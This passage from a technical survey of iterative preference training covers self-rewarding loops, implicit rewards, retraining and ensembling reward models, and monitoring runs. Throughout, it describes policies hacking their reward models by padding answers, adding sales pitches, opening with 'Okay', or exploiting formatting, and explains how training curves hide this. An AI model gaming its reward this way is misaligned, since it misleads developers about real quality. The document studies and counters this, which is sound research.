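Higher scores also leave less room to tell responses apart. An average of 4.1 is 0.9 below the maximum, while an average of 4.7 is only 0.3 below. The judge partly offset this by giving fractional scores such as 4.75, although the instructions asked for whole numbers. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds, and according to the paper, the meta-judge's remaining position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

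### Implicit rewards and replayed data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop on the log-ratio instead. Their method, *DICE*, starts from a model that has already been through DPO. In each round the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the code scores them with

score = β log(π/πref) − α × length

Here π is the latest policy and πref is the policy from the round before. The best and worst responses form a pair. The code searches for the α at which chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. In the first round for Zephyr, a 7B model, this reduced the difference in average length from 1,031 characters to −21.

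DICE then mixes the new pairs with replayed pairs from the dataset used for the initial DPO training, to keep the policy from forgetting what it learnt there. The replayed pairs come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human preference data. They made up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for a Llama 3 8B model.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The prompted judge is the same starting model, asked to grade its own responses without special training in grading.

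| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Prompted judge, Zephyr 7B | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| DICE, Llama 3 8B | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Prompted judge, Llama 3 8B | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

Over two rounds, DICE gained 8.02 points with Zephyr and 9.35 with Llama 3. A third round erased most of those gains.

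Most of the first-round gain depended on the length adjustment. Without replay, Zephyr's win rate reached 18.9% with the adjustment and 13.3% without it, barely above its starting point. Chen and colleagues also tried a length penalty in the loss, as Park and colleagues had done, but the win rate reached at most 16.3%. This supports changing the pairs rather than the loss when the scorer strongly favours length. However, doubling α cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

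Replay had a smaller effect. Removing it lowered the best result from 20.71% to 18.88% for Zephyr and from 27.55% to 26.93% for Llama 3. The 18.88% matches Zephyr's result after a single round, so the second round apparently brought no gain without replay. Replay added only 0.15 points in the first round, so it may matter more as the loop continues, although it did not prevent the decline in the third round.

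Too much replay hurt performance. Raising its share to half lowered Llama 3's win rate to 23.6%, and two rounds on the old pairs alone left Zephyr's below 5%. Llama 3, the stronger model, scored 39.1% on ArenaHard both without replay and with the best amount of it, so the case for using replay with that model is weak.

The earlier calculation for a moving reference helps explain why DICE stops improving. If the initial DPO run learns a reward r exactly, its implicit reward is r plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Without the length adjustment or replay, training on that reward gives the next policy the same implicit reward. In this idealised case, each round only strengthens preferences the policy has already learnt. In practice, the log-ratio also reflects any side effects of the last update, and the next round can reinforce them.

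### Implicit against separate reward models

In most comparisons, implicit rewards generalise less well than separate reward models. Lin and colleagues trained both on the same preference data. The two were equally accurate on test data from the same source, but on data from other sources, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

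The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1%. Labels from the separate reward model raised it to 13.9%, and implicit rewards to 11.1%. With either scorer, nearly all of the improvement came in the first round.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* found the same ordering with small models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The separate reward model was better at picking the best and worst responses from groups of 2 to 16. When both kinds of model were trained on randomly flipped labels, only the implicit one could memorise them, which suggests that implicit rewards fit labelling mistakes more easily.

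Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the particular tokens in a response, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

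An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them doesn't seem to explain why these models do worse. Razin and colleagues tested one on a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The model identified correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any. They also report that models trained to answer whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the reward, behave like separate reward models. The problem therefore seems to come from the log-ratio, not from using a language model as the scorer.

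Chen and colleagues found the opposite ordering on responses sampled in DICE's first round. On 500 pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. An implicit reward may do well on text its own policy has just written, because the wording is familiar. The test covered only the first round, so it does not show whether that accuracy lasted. *Towards Bridging the Gap* also tested generated responses, but its gold reward was a separate reward model, which may have favoured scorers of the same kind.

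### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

A simpler kind of self-labelling rewards each response by its log-probability under the current policy. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse this case. If each round uses the last policy as the reference, the exact solution is

π_new ∝ π × exp(log π/β) = π^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a policy gives one answer to a problem 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Training raises the first answer's share whether or not it is correct. With β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. With β = 0.1, it reaches 99% in one round.

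If the more common answer is correct on 70% of problems, average accuracy starts at 54% and rises to 68% after three rounds at β = 1, but it can never pass 70%. The policy also becomes almost certain of its wrong answers on the other 30% of problems.

Fu and colleagues prove that iteration can overcome a poor starting model, where "poor" means uncertain. They measure this by the average of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, so lower is better. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time scores 1.1, while a model that gives the right answer half the time scores 2. The influence of this starting value shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem guarantees that the policy will become self-consistent, but not that its responses will match human preferences.

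Related work treats the same process as a failure. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites several studies in which rewards based on a model's own answers pushed the model towards its initial majority answer or a trivial consensus. The paper's theory does not cover the prompted judging of Yuan and colleagues, because a judge can give a common answer a low score. The paper also warns that even random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math, a model family often used in such experiments, so developers should check any gains on other models.

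### Anchors against collapse

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods for reinforcement learning collapsed on both mathematics datasets it used. One of its remedies takes the labels from a separate copy of the model, whose weights follow a running average of the policy's, so a sudden change in the policy has little immediate effect on the labels. With this remedy, training remained stable on both datasets. Accuracy hardly improved when the copy never changed, so the copy had to update, but more slowly than the policy.

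The other remedy labels the model's answers to a question using its answers to a rephrased version, and vice versa. This usually beat majority voting on either version alone or on both together, so the benefit came from the cross-labeling rather than from having more questions.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also relies on agreement, by training a model to give consistent preferences across its different internal reward signals. Such checks can remove erratic labels, but they cannot detect an error that all the signals share. Replayed preference data and an outside judge for choosing checkpoints can reveal a shared error because they add evidence from outside the policy, as long as the outside labels do not contain the same error.

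### How many rounds have helped

Only Meta-Rewarding clearly improved for four self-labelled rounds, the longest run in these experiments. Self-Rewarding with the length rule improved for three rounds, then gained 0.6 points on AlpacaEval in the fourth while its ArenaHard score slipped. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two self-labelled rounds, both of which helped. DICE improved for two rounds and declined in the third.

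The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Meta-Rewarding drew 5,000 prompts for each round from a pool of 20,000, whereas DICE reused the same set in every round. Chen and colleagues suspect that changing the prompts would have made the third-round decline smaller, but they did not test this.

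## Retraining the scorer and choosing where each round starts

A reward model trained on outside labels avoids the circularity of self-labelling, but it goes out of date as the policy changes. The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the latest responses and retrain the reward model before the next round. In the most detailed study of this practice, a simulation with small models, the best results came from keeping all the old labels and restarting the policy from the SFT checkpoint each round, though some overoptimisation remained.

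### Labels where the policy now writes

New labels can correct the mistake described earlier, in which a poor response wins its only comparison by chance. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that a reward model fitted exactly to that comparison gives the response an unlimited advantage, so the policy learns to write it.

If the reward model stays frozen, the mistake recurs in every later round. If the developer instead labels new responses and retrains the reward model on them, the poor response now appears often in the training data and loses most of its comparisons.

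This correction works only if the policy still writes alternatives to the overrated response. In the earlier example with a moving reference, the share of needlessly padded answers rose to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. If a developer labels 1,000 random pairs after each round, about 390, 210 and 90 of them will contain one padded and one plain answer. In those pairs, people would choose each kind about equally often, which would teach the reward model that padding has no value. The other pairs contain no such evidence, so relabelling is more informative before nearly all responses use the exploit.

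*Cooper* (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one updated alongside the policy, using mathematics problems. With the frozen model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating therefore prevented the collapse, but a developer who stopped the frozen run before it collapsed would have reached almost the same accuracy.

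Some methods adapt the reward model without collecting human labels on the policy's new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits it to the current policy using only the original comparisons, and reports a higher final reward than standard PPO. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differed between normal responses and those that exploited the reward model. D2PO, described earlier, does collect such labels, but only in small numbers.

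### A simulation of four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how best to carry information from one round to the next. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on example answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labellers.

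Each of the four rounds ran as follows.

1. The previous round's policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. In round one, the SFT checkpoint wrote them.
2. The gold model labelled the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model, always starting from the same base model, trained on the selected comparisons for five passes.
4. The policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps.

Wolf and colleagues scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except for the one that combined the latest comparisons, the latest reward model and a restart from the SFT checkpoint, which they ran with four.

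The four rounds together took about 35 hours per seed on one A100, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. At $4 an hour, eight seeds of one configuration would cost about $1,700. Each seed needs 4,000 comparisons, so human labels at $1 each would cost $4,000 per seed, or $32,000 for all eight, which is why the experiment used a simulated labeller.

| Choice | Option | Result by round four |
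|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest 1,000 only | Much better than round one |
| Comparisons | Equal samples from every round, 1,000 in total | Slightly better than the latest alone |
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Best |
| Reward | Latest reward model | About as good as the combinations at 70M |
| Reward | Mean or minimum of all rounds' models | Little gain at 70M, close to pooling at 160M |
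| Reward | One model with averaged weights | Little gain |
| Starting policy | SFT checkpoint | Most robust |
| Starting policy | Between the last starting point and the last policy | Improved steadily but stayed behind |
| Starting policy | Last policy | Average gold reward no higher than zero |

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed every round with pooled comparisons and a restart from the SFT checkpoint. The best gold reward at a given KL divergence also rose, though by less each round. For most methods, the gains had flattened after three rounds.

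Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward model scores and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy was far from the SFT checkpoint, and they diverged fastest in round one. PPO pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, so errors in scoring those responses can do damage before they show in the average.

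### Pooling, sampling or replacing the comparisons

Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same. In round four, the reward model trained only on the latest data used 1,000 comparisons, as many as in round one, but led to a much better policy. Above a KL divergence of about 200, the gold reward fell below zero in round one but stayed positive in round four for every method that restarted from the SFT checkpoint.

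Pooling all 4,000 comparisons gave a further improvement, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the rounds did not perform as well, and including each instruction exactly once in the sample helped only slightly. The number of comparisons therefore seems to have mattered more than how evenly the sample covered the instructions.

Old comparisons can also contain contrasts that new ones lack. For example, if nearly every current answer is padded, the old comparisons may be the only ones in which a plain answer beats a padded one.

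Pooling makes reward-model training longer with each round, so over four equal rounds the model trains on ten rounds' worth of comparisons instead of four. Under the earlier hardware assumptions, with an 8B reward model and 20,000 pairs a round, making one pass over each round's training set would take about 9.4 GPU-hours in total with pooling and 3.8 without. The difference is about $23, or $110 with five passes. The labels for those rounds would cost $80,000 at $1 each, so discarding old ones to save training time makes little financial sense.

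The advantage of pooling may be smaller in a larger project. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and the first round here had only 1,000. Training for five passes over so little data could also have hurt the first reward model, since Zhu and colleagues note that reward models often start to overfit after one pass. They suggest replacing each label with a mixture of the label and the model's own prediction, similar to the dynamic labels in POWER-DL.

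The logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues may help explain why the gains flattened. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises log M by 0.69, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by only 0.29. This explanation does not apply to methods that kept the dataset at 1,000 comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues report flattening for most methods, so something else probably contributed.

### Combining reward models

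A developer who has trained a reward model in each round can combine the models instead of their training data. The simplest method is to average their scores. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, because a response then gets a high reward only if every model scores it highly. Averaging the models' weights instead produces a single model, which takes no longer to run than any one of the originals.

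With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these did much better than using the latest model alone, possibly because including older models brings back their errors. Suppose the reward models from four rounds give padding an extra 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0. The latest model no longer rewards padding, but the mean of the four still adds 0.3. Taking the minimum protects against a model that overrates a response, but a single model that underrates a response can pull its score down.

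With 160M-parameter reward models, the mean and the minimum improved considerably and nearly matched pooling by round four. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that the poor performance of ensembles at 70M may not apply to the reward models used in practice.

Earlier evidence for ensembles comes from training within a single round. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In addition to the mean and the minimum, they tested

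reward = mean − λ × variance

which lowers the reward of responses on which the models disagree. If five models score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3, the minimum is 2 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 1. A response that every model scores 2.5 gets 2.5 under all three rules. The mean therefore prefers the response that one model may have badly overrated, and the other two rules prefer the response on which the models agree.

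Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n selection, with n up to 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance rule, but the mean did overoptimise when labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

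Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

In the worked example, scoring with an ensemble of five 8B reward models instead of one would raise the time for a round from 10 GPU-hours to about 15. The weights of all five would fill an 80 GB GPU, though a DPO loop can load the models one at a time. At the A100 price, the extra scoring costs about $20 a round, which is little compared with the cost of human labels, but training the five models adds to the bill. An error that all five share also won't show up as disagreement between them.

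### Where to restart the policy

Starting each round from the last policy keeps its progress but also its flaws. Wolf and colleagues tried this with reward models trained on equal samples from every round. The policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that used the same sampling but restarted from the SFT checkpoint improved each round, so the difference came from the starting policy.

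Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which after long training left the policy's responses too similar for PPO to find better ones. The KL penalty was also weaker than it appeared because it penalized divergence only from the current round's starting policy, as with the moving reference discussed earlier.

Their compromise was to interpolate the weights:

next start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last policy

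At η = 1, the next round continues from the last policy. At η = 0.5, it keeps half of the last round's change in weights. Interpolation improved average gold reward steadily over the four rounds, and more so with the larger reward model. It could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised badly, and it did not reach the reward achieved by restarting from the SFT checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues think it might do so with more rounds.

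Restarting keeps some of what was learnt in earlier rounds, because the reward model is trained on labels for responses from those rounds. But the policy itself has to learn the same behaviour again, which takes more computation and limits how far it can get in a fixed number of steps. Bai and colleagues accepted this and restarted from the SFT checkpoint every time.

A restarted policy also needs a reward model that works over the whole course of training. A reward model trained only on the latest responses may misjudge the simpler responses that a restarted policy writes first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by McKinney and colleagues that rewards learnt during training can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired rewards did work for new policies, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task,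 performance deteriorated when training continued for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper therefore recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as the repair process.

Choosing a starting point is more complicated with DPO than with PPO, which generates new responses from the restarted policy after a restart. A DPO loop that restarts from the SFT checkpoint but uses pairs from the latest policy trains on responses that its current weights may rarely produce. Pooling pairs across rounds should reduce this mismatch, because some come from earlier policies. Xu and colleagues combined a restart with pooled pairs in the original Iterative DPO, but they did not compare this combination with the alternatives.

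### Larger models and other tests

The simulation's KL penalty of 0.0001 was almost negligible, subtracting only 0.02 from the reward even at a divergence of 200. The penalty that Coste and colleagues used would have subtracted 2. The policies could therefore overoptimise far more than most developers would allow, which probably exaggerated the advantage of restarting. The labels also came from a single gold model, so they lacked the disagreement found among people. Wolf and colleagues note that studies of repeated data collection with DPO have mostly measured sample efficiency, so their ranking of the options remains untested with DPO.

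A larger experiment was less favourable to retraining. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counselling, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The scores the reward model gave the policy rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate counselling benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end. By then about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

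Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring response free of the known exploits with a response that showed at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved on MindEval and then declined, mostly because of different exploits. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it didn't indicate that either version could be exploited.

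This was one round of correction, and it added no new human judgements. The original reward model's scores helped choose the preferred responses, so the new pairs could have passed on its other errors. The experiment shows that fixing a list of known exploits was not enough, but it does not test repeated human relabelling at this scale.

Dynalize adjusts the reward during training without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, a language model looks for undesirable habits in responses that the reward model scores highly, and may write a new penalty. A judge model checks every response, and the reward falls by 0.5 for each penalty that applies. With the original reward model, the MindEval average near the end of training was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 without it. Dynalize also did better than the retrained reward model alone. It can only penalise habits that have already appeared,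 and the judge adds computation for every response.

Retraining can also fail because the reward model is too simple. Suppose the ideal answer has 400 tokens, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Comparisons between short answers teach it to favour length, and the policy's answers grow past 400 tokens. If retraining then uses only these overlong answers, the reward model learns to favour brevity and the policy's answers become too short again, so new labels keep reversing the error without removing it.

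Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found a related failure in simulations with a known true reward. The policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, even though the reward model was repeatedly retrained on its outputs. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. They argue that the policy should account for how its responses will change the next reward model. Their correction lowers the score of responses that the current reward model seems to overrate.

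The experiment testing this used Llama-3.2-1B and 500 alternating updates. One version used the simulated labeller's true preferences to identify overrated responses, and it won 63% of decided comparisons against the standard loop. A more practical version, which estimated the overrating from changes between successive reward models, won only 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The experiment retrained only the reward model's final layer, which may have made the problem worse than it would be with full retraining.

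The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises another concern, that the policy and an adapting scorer can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Forecasting a retrained model's effect

A developer can estimate how a new reward model will change the policy before paying for another round. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do this with responses from the current policy, scored by both the old and the new reward model. For any measurable feature of a response, such as length,

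expected change ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with (new score − old score)

The code calculates the covariance among responses to the same prompt and averages it over prompts. The constant κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains.

The four answers about the sea have 600, 300, 250 and 200 tokens and old scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. If a retrained model scores them 1.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0, the changes are −0.8, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The longest answer lost the most and the shortest gained the most, so the covariance between length and score change is negative (about −71), and we would expect answers to get shorter.

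Wang and colleagues tested the method on six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already trained for 600 steps. They trained each policy for another 200 steps with each of nine versions of the reward model, making 54 runs. The forecast gave a consistent sign across the six policies for 20 changes, and it predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes. These figures leave out two of the eight edited reward models. Under those two, which rewarded closing summaries more and headers less, answers kept getting longer until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit.

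Forecasts of reward hacking were reliable for a shorter time. Over the first 30 steps, the method ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened or narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. By step 200, the ranking of the edited models had reversed, although three genuine upgrades of the reward model kept their order. So a forecast made at the start of a round may be wrong by the end of the round, and a developer would need to repeat it with responses from a later checkpoint.

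### Traits that always accompany quality

New labels cannot correct a scorer's preference for a harmless-looking trait if the trait appears in every good response and in no bad one. A label records which response was better, but not why. Suppose every accurate answer from a policy ends with a sales pitch, no inaccurate answer does, and people choose the accurate answers despite the pitch. If accuracy adds 1 to a response's score and the pitch adds 0, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the accurate answer wins 73% of comparisons. It predicts the same if accuracy adds 0 and the pitch adds 1, or if each adds 0.5. More labels on similar responses make the 73% estimate more precise, but do not show how much of the score should come from accuracy and how much from the pitch.

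Once the policy adds the pitch to every answer, both responses in each new pair contain it, so the labels carry no information about it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that retraining the scorer slowed the spread of such a trait only from the fourth round onward, and that gains in quality slowed too.

Separating the trait from quality requires pairs that differ in only one of them. A program could delete the pitch from a response and leave everything else unchanged, and people could then compare the two versions. Wang and colleagues used about 600 such pairs per feature to change how much headers, list markers and other features affected their reward models' scores. They chose the labels themselves because they wanted to create known changes, not measure what people prefer.

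The pairs came from SFT models, and the changes did not always carry over to responses from the trained policies. The edits changed the value of list markers by an average of 0.88 standard deviations of the reward model's score on new responses from an SFT model, but by only 0.32 on responses from the trained policies. For headers and bold text, the figures were 0.73 and 0.64. A developer who wants to correct a trained policy should therefore make the pairs from its latest responses. This works only for traits that the developer has already noticed and that a program can remove cleanly, which rules out length.

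## Detecting a failing run and deciding when to stop

Developers can correct a scorer's errors only if they notice that the policy is exploiting them, and they cannot see this in the curves that training software displays by default.

### What the training curves leave out

Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the average score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the scorer. The DPO loss also falls in both cases, because it measures only how well the policy separates chosen responses from rejected ones. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and KL curves together do not show the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. According to the paper, developers often run a separate evaluation only on the final checkpoint, or not at all.

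*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter image-and-text model whose training reward rose throughout while an independent evaluator's score fell. The share of responses that counted as reward hacking reached 42.6%, and it was even higher among responses whose reward had improved on the SFT model's. A developer who can read only a few responses should therefore start with those whose reward has risen.

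Waiting until the end of a round to check for failure can be too late. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that DPO can overoptimise before it completes a single pass through the data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO and a weighted variant performed worse after training on the full dataset than after 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting to the prompts as a possible cause but does not test this.

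### When two judges disagree

A separate judge helps only if its errors differ from the training scorer's. Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers, which lowers their true quality by 0.5. If the judge overrates padded answers by 0.8, their scores will rise by 0.3. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even scorers with different random seeds or underlying models can share the errors that optimisation exploits. A developer can test a judge on pairs where people disagreed with the training scorer. If the judge usually agrees with the scorer on these pairs, it will add little information.

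Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated their chat runs with two versions of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

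Online DPO scored 83.1 on AlpacaEval with the older judge and 62.8 with GPT-4o. The starting model scored higher with GPT-4o than with the older judge, so GPT-4o is not simply stricter. Training raised the score by 55.8 points with the older judge and 30.8 with GPT-4o. On ArenaHard, which method scored higher depended on the judge. Online DPO led GRPO by 5.1 points with the older judge, while GRPO led by 3.9 with GPT-4o, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either case.

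Both judges found that training helped, so their disagreement does not show that the gain was false. The older judge may share more of the reward model's preferences, but the experiment did not test this. A developer should use the same judges throughout a run and be cautious about an improvement that only one of them finds.

### What length control corrects

Length-controlled win rates, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), remove one known bias from the judge's verdicts. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified form,

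P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(m + c + b × d)

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, c depends on the instruction, d is the difference in length, and b is the effect of length on the judge. The code then sets d to zero for every instruction and averages the predictions. If m is 0.4, c is 0 and b × d is 0.6, the predicted preference is 73% with the length term and 60% without it.

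*RainbowPO* reports that this adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted score is useful for comparing models from different developers, but weaker evidence that it is useful for comparing rounds of a single loop, where training may have exploited a preference that the scorer and the judge share.

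The regression does not include formatting or tone, so any credit for headings, bold text or confident wording can remain in m. Lanchantin and colleagues describe their two benchmarks as controlling for length and style, but AlpacaEval's adjustment covers only length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length-controlled win rate does not measure changes in other features, such as confidence. A policy that stopped padding its answers but became overconfident could therefore appear only to have improved.

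If every answer is about 3,000 characters longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, so the length-adjusted win rate depends on extrapolation. A developer could also add counts of headings and list markers to the regression, but tone is harder to measure.

### Losses outside the rewarded task

Problems with checkable answers can be scored without a judge, so a judge's preferences don't affect their scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used such problems to test online DPO models trained on chat, mathematics, or both. GPT-4o judged the models' responses on the chat benchmarks.

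| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on chat alone cut AMC23 accuracy from 23.7% to 15.0%, in addition to the fall on Math500 mentioned earlier. AMC23 is a small test, but the drop on Math500 is almost eight times the reported standard error. Liu and colleagues' length-penalised model also lost accuracy on GSM8K while its chat scores rose.

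Training on chat and mathematics together prevented the loss. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 31.7% on AMC23, close to the results of training on mathematics alone. It also scored higher on chat than the chat-only model, but it used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000 and could train for ten times as many steps. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that mathematics training helps chat scores because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions.

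The order of training mattered too. The model trained on mathematics and then chat had the highest AlpacaEval score but the lowest accuracy on both mathematics tests, so a developer using AlpacaEval alone would have chosen the model that was worst at mathematics. These results favour including checkable problems in every round over training on them once at the start. The problems used to monitor the run must stay out of the training set.

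Accuracy can fall for reasons other than reward hacking. The policy may have forgotten a skill, or its answers may be in a format that the checking program cannot parse. Reading some of the failed answers can usually show the cause.

### When the samples become too narrow

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

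If a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.20, and if the model is certain, it is zero. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged entropy over all the tokens in their sampled responses. In mathematics, the average fell substantially with every method except offline DPO, where they could not have detected a fall because the samples came from an older model. Average response length stayed stable, so tracking length would not have revealed the fall in entropy.

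The fall was smaller in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this may be because chat answers improve gradually and the reward model gives graded scores, whereas the mathematics checker marks answers only as right or wrong.

When the samples for each prompt are less varied, more prompts yield no preference pair because their answers are all correct or all incorrect. Average accuracy does not reveal this. Two policies can both have 50% accuracy, but with eight samples per prompt, one that solves every problem half the time yields a pair for nearly every prompt, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest yields none. Developers should therefore track the share of prompts that yield no pair.

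That share is of little use with a reward model, because its scores rarely tie. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a policy's responses receive similar rewards, policy-gradient training raises both the reward model's score and the true reward slowly. DPO, however, ignores the size of the score gap, so it can keep making large updates based on scoring errors. The paper also shows that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but similar scores to another's. A reward model that worked in the first round may therefore stop being useful even if its accuracy on a fixed test set stays the same.

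An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability more widely. Lanchantin and colleagues tried four bonus sizes in mathematics, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but found it difficult to keep entropy stable and left the problem to future work. A policy might also earn the bonus by varying its wording without trying different solutions. Low entropy can be harmless if the policy has learnt the right answers, so it is more informative alongside the share of prompts without a preference pair.

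### Signals from inside the models

Some researchers look for reward hacking in a model's internal representations. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each response into a set of numbers that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were far from the SFT model's responses in this compressed space, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close.

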